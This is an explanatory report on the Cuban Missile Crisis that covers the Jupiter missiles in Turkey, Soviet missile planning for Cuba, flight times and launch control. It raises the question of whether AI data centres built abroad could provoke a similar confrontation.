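# Missiles in Cuba and Turkey in 1962, and whether AI facilities abroad could cause a similar crisis

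## The missiles, the distances and the question

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, about 150 km from Florida. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly shipped the missiles there over the summer and early autumn. The United States already had similar nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Italy and Turkey. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the Cuban launch sites, and President John F. Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. On 22 October he told the public on television and announced a naval "quarantine" on weapons bound for Cuba. The American bomber and missile command went to its second-highest state of alert for weeks. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to take the missiles home. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters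 from Turkey; the last of them left service in April 1963. Norris (2012) writes in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that historians generally agree the world has never come closer to nuclear war.

Both governments had made a forward deployment, meaning that each had put its own weapons in another state, the host, nearer to its rival. The Soviet Union resented the Jupiters but tolerated them, whereas the United States responded to the missiles in Cuba by preparing to invade. That difference is relevant again because American companies now plan very large data centres for artificial intelligence in other countries, and one of these could someday stand close to a rival who fears it. This report discusses the missiles first because much of the danger in 1962 came from their range, their flight time and the time their crews needed to fire them.

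### Range and flight time

A ballistic missile's engine runs only for the first minutes of flight. After that, gravity, air drag and the speed already gained determine where the missile lands, according to the National Academies' *Regional Missile Threats to the Russian Federation and the United States*. The Arms Control Association classes these missiles by maximum range. Medium-range missiles fly 1,000 to 3,000 km, intermediate-range missiles 3,000 to 5,500 km, and intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) farther than that. The labels have shifted over the years. The US military called the Jupiter an intermediate-range missile, while *SM-78 Jupiter*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), classes it as medium-range. Of the two Soviet missiles meant for Cuba, American analysts called the R-12 (SS-4 to NATO) medium-range and the R-14 (SS-5) intermediate-range.

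An ICBM can reach its target from its owner's soil. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ballistic vs. Cruise Missiles Fact Sheet* (2017) gives the example of a Russian ICBM that could fly the 9,156 km from Krasnoyarsk in Siberia to Chicago. A base in an allied country would add little to its reach. A medium-range missile threatens only targets within a couple of thousand kilometres of its launcher, so moving the launcher changes which countries it threatens. This mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union in 1962, which by Norris's count had about 42 ICBMs that could hit the United States and over 550 R-12s and R-14s, many of them probably aimed at Europe. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that the shorter-range missiles could strike American targets from Cuba as easily as ICBMs could from home. They were also cheaper. Garthoff (1962), in *The Military Significance of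 the Soviet Missile Bases in Cuba*, a secret State Department memorandum of 27 October, warned that without an effective quarantine the Soviet Union could multiply the launchers on the island until they threatened the whole strategic balance.

The Jupiter base in Turkey, Çiğli air base, is near Izmir on the Aegean coast, about 2,070 km from Moscow in a straight line. CSIS gives the Jupiter a range of 2,400 km, while an Army history on the website Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System gives 1,500 nautical miles, or about 2,780 km. The difference looks like a confusion of units, since 1,500 ordinary miles is about 2,400 km. Either range was enough to reach Moscow.

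The missiles in Cuba had less range to spare. San Cristóbal, in the west of the island, is about 1,890 km from Washington. *R-12 / SS-4 SANDAL*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives the R-12 a range of 2,080 km, about 200 km more than it needed to reach Washington. American intelligence put the range at 1,020 nautical miles, or about 1,890 km, according to the Office of the Historian's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, an assessment dated 19 October 1962. On that estimate, Washington was at the very limit of the missile's range. Norris, using a figure close to that of FAS, puts Washington, Cincinnati, New Orleans, Houston and Dallas within range.

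The Cuban launch sites for the R-14 were still under construction in October. FAS's *R-14 / SS-5 SKEAN* lists a range of up to 4,500 km and a Western estimate of 2,200 nautical miles, about 4,070 km. Even at the lower figure, the missile could have reached all of the mainland United States from Cuba except a strip of the Pacific coast from San Francisco northwards.

Flight times need some estimating. A Jupiter fired to its full range of 2,780 km took about 17 minutes from lift-off to impact. Over such distances the time grows roughly with the square root of the distance *d*, so a fair approximation is

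time ≈ 17 minutes × √(*d* / 2,780 km)

which gives nearly 15 minutes from Çiğli to Moscow and 14 from San Cristóbal to Washington. The rule becomes unreliable at intercontinental distances, where the curve of the earth matters more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation allows three to five minutes for an ICBM's powered ascent and around 20 for its long coast through space, to which one must add the final descent.

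| Missile and route | Range of missile | Distance | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, Çiğli to Moscow | 2,400–2,780 km | 2,070 km | 15 minutes |
| R-12, San Cristóbal to Washington | 1,890–2,080 km | 1,890 km | 14 minutes |
| R-14, western Cuba to Washington | 4,070–4,500 km | 1,850 km | 14 minutes |
| ICBM, Krasnoyarsk to Chicago | over 5,500 km | 9,156 km | 25–30 minutes |

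Launching from nearby therefore saved an attacker roughly 10 to 15 minutes. Warning time is shorter than flight time because it runs only from the moment somebody detects the attack. Launching from Cuba would also have made detection harder, because American early-warning radars faced north, towards the route that ICBMs and bombers from the Soviet Union would take, and Garthoff noted that none covered the southern approaches. Washington could therefore have had at most 14 minutes' warning, and perhaps almost none.

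### First strike, and the missile that cannot wait

Minutes of warning matter because the defender can use them to save its forces from a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy those forces before they can be used. A successful first strike would leave the victim little to retaliate with, and each side relied on the threat of retaliation to keep the other from attacking. Bombers are the obvious target. Many can be in the air within half an hour, but most would be destroyed on the runway if the warning came only a few minutes ahead.

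Garthoff estimated that the launchers in Cuba, once complete, would increase the number of missiles the Soviet Union could land on the United States in a first salvo by over 40 percent. About 40 percent of American strategic bombers were on bases within range of the R-12s, and nearly all were within range of the R-14s. In a surprise attack at the end of 1962, the missiles in Cuba would reduce the number of American weapons that survived ready to fire by about 30 percent, leaving about 15 percent of the original force. This implies that a little over 20 percent would survive without the missiles in Cuba.

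Garthoff thought it very unlikely that the fall from 21 to 15 would tempt Moscow into war. He noted that what survived could still do considerable destruction and that no Soviet planner could count on complete surprise. His figures were also unreliable, and the errors have opposite effects. He assumed 75 Soviet ICBM launchers where Norris counts about 42 ICBMs, which makes the proportional gain from Cuba larger than he supposed. But he believed that 20 of the R-12 launchers were fully operational, whereas the Soviet missile commander on the island later said that only six to eight missiles were ready on 28 October. The memorandum is good evidence of what an informed American official feared that weekend, but weaker evidence of what the missiles could have done.

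A missile based close to a rival can also endanger its owner if it is exposed and slow to launch. Military planners call a launch site "soft" when it has no protection against a nearby explosion, and the Jupiter sites were very soft. According to *Jupiter (SM-78/PGM-19A)* (1996), the missiles stood upright on open pads at fixed positions, with only a ring of metal panels around the base to keep the weather off the crew. Before launch, the crew had to pump in about 30,000 pounds of kerosene and 68,000 pounds of liquid oxygen. This took about 15 minutes, and a Soviet missile fired from across the Black Sea could arrive sooner.

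If the Soviets struck first, a Jupiter would probably never be launched. The missile was therefore useful mainly for striking first or launching on suspicion of an attack, and Soviet officers could work this out. That gave Moscow reason to suspect a first strike and to destroy the missile early in any serious crisis, which in turn gave its owner a reason to fire it even earlier. Seydi (2010), in *Turkish-American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, concludes that the Jupiters would provoke an attack rather than deter one. In January 1963, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff described the Jupiter as soft, "relatively vulnerable" and first-generation in a paper available from the National Security Archive (1963).

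The Jupiters made sense in a first strike only as a small, early-arriving part of a much larger American attack. Fifteen missiles in Turkey could not disarm the Soviet Union, and CSIS notes that the Jupiters, which typically missed by 1.8 km, were too inaccurate to destroy hardened targets. Their inaccuracy mattered less in 1962 than it would later because, like the Jupiters, most Soviet missiles were still in the open. By FAS's dates, the first R-12 regiment in protected silos went on alert only on 1 January 1963.

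The R-12s in Cuba had the same weakness, but worse. Their fuel could be stored, unlike the Jupiter's liquid oxygen, but Western analysts still put the normal reaction time at a soft site at one to three hours, according to FAS. The Office of the Historian's *Supplement 2 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, dated 21 October, gave a longer estimate for Cuba, counting a site as fully operational if it could fire its first load within about six to eight hours. A missile that would reach Washington in 14 minutes might thus take most of a working day to prepare, while American aircraft were photographing the island. The delay reassured the United States but also tempted it to bomb the sites.

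One solution was to shelter the missile in a hardened silo, where it was also quicker to fire. According to FAS, Western analysts estimated the R-12's normal reaction time at such sites at five to fifteen minutes. Another was to make the missile hard to find. The US Army had designed the Jupiter to move by road and argued around 1957 that fixed sites would increase the threat of atomic devastation to the host countries. The Air Force, which took over the programme, saw little benefit in mobility and chose fixed pads. The Jupiter was eventually replaced by Polaris, a solid-fuelled missile launched from submarines, so it needed no host country's territory and had no fixed pad for an attacker to target.

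### Who can fire: joint control

Placing a weapon on another country's territory also raises the question of who decides to use it. Under the NATO arrangement of the late 1950s, the host country was to own the missiles and supply the crews, while the United States trained those crews and kept custody of the nuclear warheads. A two-key system, often called "dual key", physically required an officer from each country to act before a missile could be launched, so either could stop a launch. For the Jupiters in Turkey, Seydi describes a similar political rule, under which NATO's supreme commander in Europe could order a launch only with the consent of both the American and the Turkish governments.

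On paper, this gives both governments a veto, but some American officials doubted that it would hold. In documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019), Henry Owen, a State Department planner, warned that Turkey would gain a lasting power to start a general war by firing the missiles "in haste or error". Congressional committee staff worried that the leaders of a military coup might seize poorly guarded weapons. The same collection shows that officials pressed for tighter controls before the Jupiters were installed, so the worries had some effect. Dual control addresses accidents and quarrels between owner and host, but it does little to reassure the country at which the missiles are aimed, because the two governments might agree to fire.

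Cuba had no such arrangement. According to the American assessment of 19 October, Soviet troops manned and controlled all the offensive missiles there, and any order to fire would come from the Soviet Union. Fidel Castro's government provided the sites and shared the danger but had no say in whether the missiles were fired.

### The question about AI

In AI, compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to build and run their systems. Training means building a model from data. For the most advanced models, this takes huge clusters of chips, elaborate cooling and electricity often measured in gigawatts, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a study from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, which a thief or an owner can copy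 like any other file. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do other work. Inference for the public runs better near its users, because distance adds delay, while training can happen almost anywhere that has the power and the chips.

A data centre becomes strategic, in the sense that matters for a comparison with 1962, when a rival believes that the models trained or run there could change the balance of power. Most data centres are not strategic in this sense. Brookings takes the owner's view, stressing how much value is concentrated in a single building and how quickly losing access to it could become a strategic disadvantage. It includes facilities that run models for research as well as those that train them. In 1962 the alarm came from the state that found a rival's weapons nearby. An R-12 had to be in Cuba to threaten Washington. A model can be used over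 a network from another continent, but the building that houses it has a fixed location that a neighbour can reach. Would a government treat such a facility in a nearby third country as the United States treated the missiles in Cuba, or as the Soviet Union treated the ones in Turkey?

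## How American Jupiter missiles came to Turkey, 1957 to 1962

Deploying the Jupiter missiles in Turkey took more than four years, and the Soviet Union could follow much of the process in the newspapers. NATO announced in December 1957 that it wanted American missiles in Europe, Turkey formally accepted some in October 1959, and they became operational in 1962. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both went ahead with the deployment despite having doubts about it.

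### An offer that most allies declined

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, showing that it was close to having a missile that could reach the United States. American officials worried about a "confidence" gap, in which allies would lose faith in American protection (quoted in Bernstein, 1980, *The Cuban Missile Crisis: Trading the Jupiters in Turkey?*). President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had already promised Britain sixty Thor missiles, which were similar to Jupiters, partly to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956. In December 1957 the administration won NATO's unanimous approval to place missiles in continental Europe too.

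Few governments then volunteered to take the missiles, because most feared antagonising Moscow and many expected trouble from their own voters. Eisenhower thought they had the right to refuse. In June 1959 he reminded his defence secretary, Neil McElroy, that the United States had promised not to induce any ally to accept missiles, and had offered them only to a nation that "voluntarily requested them" (Eisenhower, in *Memorandum From President Eisenhower to Secretary of Defense McElroy*).

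His officials pushed harder. On 2 January 1959 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told Greek and Turkish officers that he was ready for formal talks (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). Three weeks later McElroy announced that negotiations with France, Greece and Turkey were under way. Greece stalled, and by July the State Department was complaining that the delay was holding up "essential military requirements" and might force it to send the Greek squadron elsewhere (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Greece*). The American ambassador guessed that Athens would agree if Washington paid nearly the whole bill (Briggs, in *Telegram From the Embassy in Greece to the Department of State*). In the end only Italy and Turkey took Jupiters.

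Much of the missiles' appeal to Italy was the status they brought. The National Security Archive (2023) describes an Italian government paper from early 1963 whose author feared losing the "particular status" that Italy had gained by accepting the missiles.

### Why Turkey said yes

Turkey needed the least persuading. Its prime minister, Adnan Menderes, and his foreign minister, Fatin Rüştü Zorlu, saw themselves as the West's bulwark against communism in the region, and a 1958 coup in neighbouring Iraq had made them fear encirclement. Criss (1997), in *Strategic nuclear missiles in Turkey*, finds that they regarded the Jupiters as an excellent deterrent and a sign of status within NATO. Officials in Ankara gave little weight to the objection that the missiles would make Turkey a target, because they assumed it already was one.

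Turkey was also nearly broke. Its balance-of-payments deficit was about $350 million a year, and of the $359 million in foreign aid it received in 1958, $234 million came from the United States. In January 1958 a Turkish newspaper warned that American interest in the country's welfare might fade if Washington and Moscow reconciled. Criss suggests that Ankara saw the missiles as insurance against this, because the United States would find it hard to abandon Turkey after spending about $100 million on a squadron and storing its own warheads there. This is an inference from Turkey's circumstances, since Criss cites no Turkish document that states the bargain, but it would explain why a government that could not pay its share of NATO's airfields was so eager for another expensive project.

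Turkish critics of the plan had little chance to be heard. The press wrote of "rockets" and seldom used the word "nuclear". Sezai Orkunt, then a naval officer at the Turkish defence attaché's office in Washington, later told Criss that he and his colleagues had sent home many reports on the strategic and political drawbacks of the missiles. When he became director of intelligence for the general staff in the 1960s, he looked for the reports and found none. The Turkish military's code name for the project was İbrahim II, and the only Ottoman sultan named İbrahim was remembered as a lunatic.

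### Soviet protests and Eisenhower's comparison with Cuba

The Soviet Union objected before there was an agreement to sign. In May 1959 it sent Turkey a note in which it asked about press reports of the missiles, accused Turkey of joining in NATO's offensive aims, and hinted at measures to defend its own southern border. On 25 June it proposed a Balkan zone free of atomic weapons and called on Turkey and Italy to reconsider. Turkey replied on 13 July that nobody had forced the weapons on it. The Soviet plan would deny Turkey modern arms while leaving the Soviet Union's own in place, and Turkey took this as proof that it had decided correctly.

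Khrushchev took the Jupiters personally, regarding them as a "bone" in his throat, according to the National Security Archive. This grievance was later a factor in his decision to send missiles to Cuba. Before 1962, though, the Soviet Union responded to the deployment in Turkey only with notes, proposals and vague threats.

On 17 June 1959 Eisenhower told McElroy and Douglas Dillon, the acting secretary of state, that he was worried about offensive bases in weak countries close to the Soviet border. He said he could understand the Soviet reaction, and he likened such bases to communist missile bases in Mexico and Cuba (Dillon, in *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Herter*). Fidel Castro had been in power for less than six months, and nobody was yet proposing to put Soviet missiles in Cuba. The conversation was about Greece, but Eisenhower's description fitted Turkey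 better, since Turkey bordered the Soviet Union.

Eisenhower also said that he did not want to retreat in the face of Soviet threats, and this view prevailed over his misgivings. Dillon argued that it would be very serious to back down "apparently under threat from Khrushchev", and that treating Greece and Turkey differently from other allies would cause great difficulty, above all with the Turks. He also hoped that missiles near the border might make the Soviets take disarmament seriously. The president's misgivings led to a gentler letter assuring the Greek foreign minister that Greece could decide in its own time, but they did not change the plan for Turkey. The protests may even have helped to protect that plan, because each one made cancellation look more like surrender.

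State Department representatives asked Defense officials early in 1959 whether the missiles had to go near Izmir or Adana, where there were already many American servicemen, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. A squadron would initially need about 1,250 more people. The State Department representatives had also heard estimates of up to $120 million per squadron, though Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, thought the cost to the military aid budget would be nearer $60 million. Quarles mentioned the possibility of building protected sites in the Turkish mountains. In April, Dillon let Norstad start negotiating before either the site or the money was settled, according to a second *Memorandum of Conversation*. The Air Force wanted to be near a large port, and the missiles ended up on open pads at Çiğli, outside Izmir.

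### The agreement of 1959 and who controlled the missiles

The final negotiations were short. The American embassy received permission to open them on 10 September 1959, and Herter reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower* that the Turks had accepted the American draft, apparently without changing a word. Zorlu wanted to sign before he left for New York on 19 September, to show Khrushchev, who was about to visit the United States, that Turkey could not be bullied. Eisenhower put off the signing until well after the visit. The two notes that make up the agreement, published as *Defense: Introduction of Modern Weapons into NATO Defense Forces* (1959), are dated 18 September and 28 October. By the end of October the Turkish press was reporting an American announcement that the missiles were Jupiters and could carry nuclear warheads.

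Turkey's parliament never ratified the agreement. In a March 1963 telegram released by the National Security Archive (1963), the American embassy in Ankara recalled that Menderes's opponents had attacked him for this, among other things. Their complaint seems to have been about procedure, since Criss finds that neither the opposition nor the officers who overthrew Menderes in May 1960 questioned the missiles themselves.

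The agreement provided for fifteen Jupiters. Soldiers of both countries would be at the sites, and either government could veto a launch. Bernstein asks what would have happened if only one government had wanted to fire, and whether American troops could have stopped panicky Turkish troops from launching the missiles. Some Americans had worried about this too. In 1960, members of a congressional committee touring the nuclear storage sites in Europe were disturbed when a Turkish general said at a cocktail party that NATO should go on the offensive and "launch a preemptive war".

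Norstad's answer was to keep Americans at the missile sites. When the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told him in February 1959 that some of his officials opposed missiles for Turkey, Norstad replied that the United States could "drag out indefinitely" the arrangements that required its personnel to be present. In 1961 Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, asked the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to make sure that the Turks could not use the missiles without American cooperation. McNamara promised "the best feasible methods of control". The National Security Archive thinks he probably meant a two-key system and other measures already in use in Italy, but Criss states that the crews in Turkey would not have operated on a double-key basis. The political veto and American custody of the warheads are well documented, but it is less certain that each launcher in Turkey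 had a second physical lock.

### Kennedy's review and the case for the Jupiters

When Kennedy took office in January 1961, construction had not begun, and he could still have cancelled the deployment. On 11 February the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy urged him to do so. It called the Jupiters obsolete and recommended assigning a Polaris submarine to the area instead. The submarine would carry sixteen missiles, one more than the squadron planned for Turkey.

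On 29 March Kennedy ordered a review by the State Department, the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. He had the State Department chair it, although the Defense Department worried more that the missiles were provocative. Bernstein takes this as a sign that Kennedy cared more about Turkish feelings than about stopping the deployment. The choice of chair is weak evidence for that, but the result was consistent with it. On 22 June George McGhee of the State Department advised against cancelling. Kennedy had just had a bruising summit with Khrushchev in Vienna, and McGhee wrote that cancelling now "might seem a weakness". The Turks had reacted strongly against the idea, and Norstad had stressed the missiles' military importance.

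Promising Polaris would not have solved the problem, because the Navy had no submarine to spare in mid-1961. McNamara later said that cancelling the Jupiters without immediately replacing them with a more modern system would have caused "a psychological loss to the West". Even if a submarine had been available, the Turks would probably have found it a poor substitute, because they could not see it and would have no say in firing it.

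As a weapon for retaliation, the Jupiter was obsolete on arrival. Its pads were exposed, its fuelling was slow, and, as Bernstein points out, its skin was thin enough for a sniper's bullet to disable it. Norstad's view is harder to judge because his arguments of 1961 were still secret when Bernstein wrote. But he made his case again around the start of 1963, as he was leaving his command, opposing the withdrawal of the Jupiters as "weakening our nuclear capability". He thought withdrawal would leave targets uncovered and destroy the missiles' psychological effect.

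American war planners gave Norstad some support on the first point. They had assigned the 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey to real targets, including bomber bases and military control centres, and expected to need 90 days to reassign those targets to other weapons. The officer who briefed the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the gap in target coverage said that it would matter less after July 1963, as more ICBMs entered service. Norstad was right that the Jupiters added to what the United States could destroy, but because they were so easy to knock out, they were useful chiefly in an American first strike.

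### Installation, and the order that Kennedy did not give

Criss counts six shipments of equipment to Izmir by sea between April and September 1961 and seven by air between June 1961 and January 1962. Bernstein concludes that the missiles themselves were probably not in place until the autumn of 1961, which fits Criss's count if the first ships carried mostly support equipment. He dates the squadron's readiness to about July 1962, based on congressional hearings held in January 1963, but the National Security Archive says that all fifteen missiles were operational in March 1962. The Archive has had access to decades more of declassified records, so March may be the better date. By either account, the Kennedy administration installed the missiles.

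This matters because several people close to Kennedy later gave a different account, in which he had ordered the Jupiters removed well before October 1962 and was shocked to learn during the crisis that the bureaucracy had left them there. Two of his aides, Kenneth O'Donnell and David Powers, wrote that he had given the order five times.

The surviving record shows much less than that. Roger Hilsman, then a senior State Department official, recalled that Kennedy raised the question of withdrawal early in 1962. By his account, the Turks objected when Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, sounded them out at a NATO meeting in May, and Kennedy rejected the case for further delay that summer. On 23 August, with Soviet activity in Cuba increasing, Kennedy directed a list of studies and actions. The first item, assigned to the Defense Department, was the question "What action can be taken to get Jupiter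 missiles out of Turkey?" The list also included a study of ways to eliminate any installation in Cuba that could launch a nuclear attack on the United States. Kennedy was already thinking about the two sets of missiles together two months before the crisis.

Kennedy's question in August about what could be done to remove the Jupiters was not an order to remove them. Bernstein found no sign that the Defense Department did anything about the missiles in the next seven weeks. Henry Rowen, a Defense official, remembered that nobody discussed the item at the follow-up meeting with the president, and George Ball, by then the under secretary of state, also doubted that Kennedy had ever ordered a withdrawal. Many files were still closed in 1980, so an earlier order could have existed, but it would be odd for Kennedy to ask about his options in August if he had already given one. He evidently wanted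 the missiles gone, but until October not enough to quarrel with Turkey over them.

The last step was to hand the missiles over to the Turks. The first transfer to a Turkish crew is usually dated to 22 October 1962, the day Kennedy announced the quarantine of Cuba, though this date is less well documented than the rest of the chronology. If it is correct, Americans had been in charge of operational Jupiters for months before any Turkish crew took over a launcher. The warheads stayed in American custody after the transfer.

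## Why and how the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba, May to October 1962

Khrushchev returned from Bulgaria on 20 May 1962. The next day he asked the Presidium, the small group that ran the Soviet Communist Party, how to help Cuba "remain firm". His answer survives in a few lines of notes, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962). The Soviet Union would sign a joint defence treaty with Fidel Castro and station nuclear missiles in Cuba under Soviet command. It would do this secretly and announce it afterwards. The note-taker wrote that this would be "an offensive policy".

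Three days later the Soviet military had a plan and the Presidium had approved it. Nobody had yet asked Castro.

### Why Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba

Khrushchev said he sent the missiles to protect Cuba. In April 1961 the CIA had landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's troops had defeated them. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023), an essay based partly on newly released Soviet documents, argues that Khrushchev took the landing for a trial run and feared a full American invasion, which would overthrow Castro and humiliate Moscow. He also worried that China would use the loss of Cuba to challenge his leadership of world communism. According to the essay, he told his colleagues on 22 October, while waiting for Kennedy to speak on television, that the whole operation was meant to deter an American attack on the island. The statement is more credible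 because he made it in private, but his plan was already going wrong, which gave him reason to describe its aims modestly.

Khrushchev's fear of an American invasion was reasonable. After the Bay of Pigs, the Kennedy administration began Operation Mongoose, a covert campaign against Castro's government. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, describes how the first Mongoose files, opened in January 1989, supported what Cuban and Soviet officials had long claimed about American intentions. At a conference in Moscow that month, McNamara, Kennedy's former defence secretary, said that a Cuban leader might well have expected an invasion. One of the files, a July 1962 paper on the stationery of the defence secretary's office, included the option of using "a provocation" and overthrowing Castro by military force. It came two months after Khrushchev's decision and cannot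 have caused it, but it suggests that he had judged the danger fairly well.

Protecting Cuba does not fully explain why the Soviet Union chose missiles that could reach Washington, however, because defending the island against a landing did not require them. The Soviet plan also provided for four regiments of infantry with tanks, strong air defences and short-range nuclear weapons. An invader would have had to kill thousands of Soviet soldiers, and a published treaty would have made that clear to Washington in advance.

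They were more useful for narrowing the American lead in long-range weapons. Counts vary a little, but the United States had roughly 180 ICBMs, more than 100 Polaris missiles in submarines and well over 1,000 long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had about 150 long-range bombers and the 42 or so ICBMs that Norris counts. The plan would have put 40 launchers in Cuba:

42 + 40 = 82 launchers, an increase of 95 percent

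The American lead in land-based missiles that could hit the other side's homeland from their bases would have fallen from more than four to one to about two to one, not counting the Jupiters and other American missiles in Europe. With only the 24 R-12 launchers, the Soviet total would have been 66, an increase of 57 percent. The United States would still have been far ahead in bombers and in missiles at sea. But Khrushchev could get this increase in a few months with missiles he already had in large numbers.

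Two details of the military plan suggest that Soviet officers were thinking about the strategic balance. Malinovsky and Zakharov (1962), in *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba*, noted that each of the five missile regiments could later take another four launchers, for a total of 60. They also wanted to base seven submarines in Cuba, each with three nuclear missiles that had a range of 540 km. In September they told the Soviet commander on the island that his missile forces were "the backbone for the defense of the Soviet Union and Cuba". No surviving line of the May discussion gives the balance as Khrushchev's reason, so the argument that it was his reason rests on what he sent.

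Khrushchev resented the Jupiters and saw them as a precedent for putting Soviet missiles in Cuba. At the meeting of 22 October he complained that the Americans had surrounded his country with missile bases, and said that this had deterred the Soviet Union. According to Radchenko and Zubok, he expected the United States to put up with Soviet missiles as he had put up with American ones. There is much less evidence that he sent the missiles to trade them for the Jupiters. Neither the notes of 21 May nor the plan of 24 May mentions Turkey.

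Berlin is the weakest of the usual explanations for the deployment. Since 1958 Khrushchev had been pressing the Western powers to give up their position in West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany, and missiles in Cuba might have given him more leverage. The agenda for the Presidium session of 22 to 23 October, in the National Security Archive's *Protocol No. 60* (2022), has a single item on further steps "in regard to Cuba and Berlin". Soviet leaders evidently connected the two places once a confrontation was coming, but the agenda is weak evidence of what Khrushchev wanted in May.

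These motives could easily have worked together. A missile in Cuba could deter an attack on the island because it could hit American cities, and it also improved the Soviet position everywhere else. The evidence is strongest for fear of an invasion combined with resentment of the American bases. The strategic balance probably explains why Khrushchev chose such large missiles, and so many of them.

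### The plan of 24 May

Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, and Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, submitted their seven-page plan in a single copy. They proposed sending a complete missile division of five regiments, each with eight launchers. Three regiments would have the R-12 missile and two the longer-range R-14. The division would have 60 missiles and 60 warheads for its 40 launchers, so that half the launchers could fire twice.

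The R-12 crews could lay their own prefabricated launch pads and be ready within ten days of reaching their sites. The R-14 needed about four months of construction, with 2,000 tons of cement, 2,000 tons of metal, 120 dump trucks and many bulldozers and excavators.

Most of the remaining forces were there to protect the missiles and the island. The plan included 144 launchers for anti-aircraft missiles, 40 MiG-21 fighters, 33 Il-28 light bombers for attacking ships, 12 missile boats and coastal batteries. It also included 16 launchers for FKR cruise missiles, which had a range of 180 km, and five nuclear warheads for each launcher. Two cruisers, four destroyers and 11 submarines might follow in September on what the planners called a friendly visit. In all, the plan called for about 44,000 military personnel and 1,300 civilians, and 70 to 80 merchant ships to transport the force. The planners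 named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet far north-east, to mislead anyone who heard of it.

The Presidium's record of its 24 May decision, *Presidium Protocol No. 32 (continued)* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1962), consists of two sentences endorsing Khrushchev's proposal and adopting the plan. General Semyon Ivanov, the Defence Council's secretary, scribbled a slightly fuller account on the back of the plan. He noted that the vote was unanimous and that the plan depended on Castro's agreement. When the Presidium gave its final approval on 10 June, its members signed across the text of the first page. Radchenko and Zubok think Khrushchev wanted to make sure that none of them could disown the operation if it failed.

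### Castro's consent and Khrushchev's secrecy

A Soviet delegation reached Havana on 29 May. Sharaf Rashidov, a party official from Uzbekistan, nominally led it, but Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, handled the missile question. Biryuzov travelled as an agricultural engineer named Petrov. Castro readily agreed to take the missiles. According to Radchenko and Zubok, he saw them as a service to the whole socialist camp and as Cuba's contribution to the struggle against the United States. He later explained that Cuba could hardly expect other socialist countries to go to war for it if it refused to run a risk for them.

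Khrushchev had described the deployment to the Presidium as a way of helping Cuba, but Castro thought that Cuba was also helping the Soviet Union. This gave Castro a claim to be treated as an ally, and the deployment did depend on him. Cuban soldiers rebuilt roads and guarded the ports, and his government required that each site take up no more than 400 to 500 hectares and displace no more than six to eight families.

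In late June Castro sent his brother Raúl, the defence minister, to Moscow to negotiate the treaty. Castro said afterwards that he had wanted to publish it, since two sovereign states had every right to make such an agreement. Khrushchev refused, and the treaty stayed unpublished. He boasted to Raúl that Kennedy would do nothing and promised to send a fleet if there was trouble. But Radchenko and Zubok find that Khrushchev feared the Americans would intervene before the missiles were ready.

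Secrecy gave Khrushchev a chance to present Kennedy with working missiles, but it also meant that his government had to mislead people. Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, who commanded the nuclear warheads sent to Cuba, was loading them onto a ship near Murmansk in September when he read a Soviet statement in the local newspaper that the arms going to Cuba were purely defensive. In *The War was Averted*, a memoir he wrote as a retired general, he recalls that the statement gave him confidence in the operation. But after the crisis General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile division, recommended that in any such operation the R-12s should become ready to fire only after the two governments had concluded an open military agreement.

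### The palm trees

The plan for secrecy depended on hiding missiles more than 20 metres long from American aircraft. According to Radchenko and Zubok, Marshal Biryuzov returned from Cuba and told Khrushchev that the island's palm trees would hide them. A CIA history of Soviet deception attributes the remark about palms to Rashidov, but says Biryuzov was equally sure that the Americans would not notice the missiles. Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy prime minister, thought Biryuzov was a fool.

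Statsenko flew to Cuba on 12 July and found that the trees would do little to hide the missiles. He describes measuring the palm groves in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division* (1962). The Russian Defence Ministry declassified the report in May 2022, in a collection of over 30 documents that the Wilson Center has translated. The groves had about 50 trees to the hectare, 12 to 15 metres apart, with crowns three or four metres across that covered one-sixteenth of the ground. A missile battalion's launch area spread over six to ten square kilometres, and the troops had to hide fuel trucks, cables, roads and tents as well as the missiles.

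His officers flew over the proposed regions four times by helicopter and then examined 151 areas to find ten launch sites. In the central region the ground was rugged, the roads could not take missile trailers and there was little vegetation. They found better places, where hills 40 to 50 metres high screened flat ground on every side, but Moscow turned down two sets of these sites. One set lay outside the regions named in the General Staff's directive, and the other lay under an international air route. Some of the division's final sites were among the most exposed.

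Other problems came from planners who knew very little about Cuba:

- The rocky, wet ground made it impossible to dig shelters for the troops, so they lived in tents, which Statsenko thought were among the clearest signs of their presence.
- The soil also forced the crews to surround the launch pads with crushed stone and pour strips of concrete, which were much harder to hide than pads laid on grass.
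- Their camouflage nets were made for northern vegetation and stood out against the bright tropical leaves.
- Cuban power stations supplied electricity at 60 hertz, which the Soviet equipment could not use.
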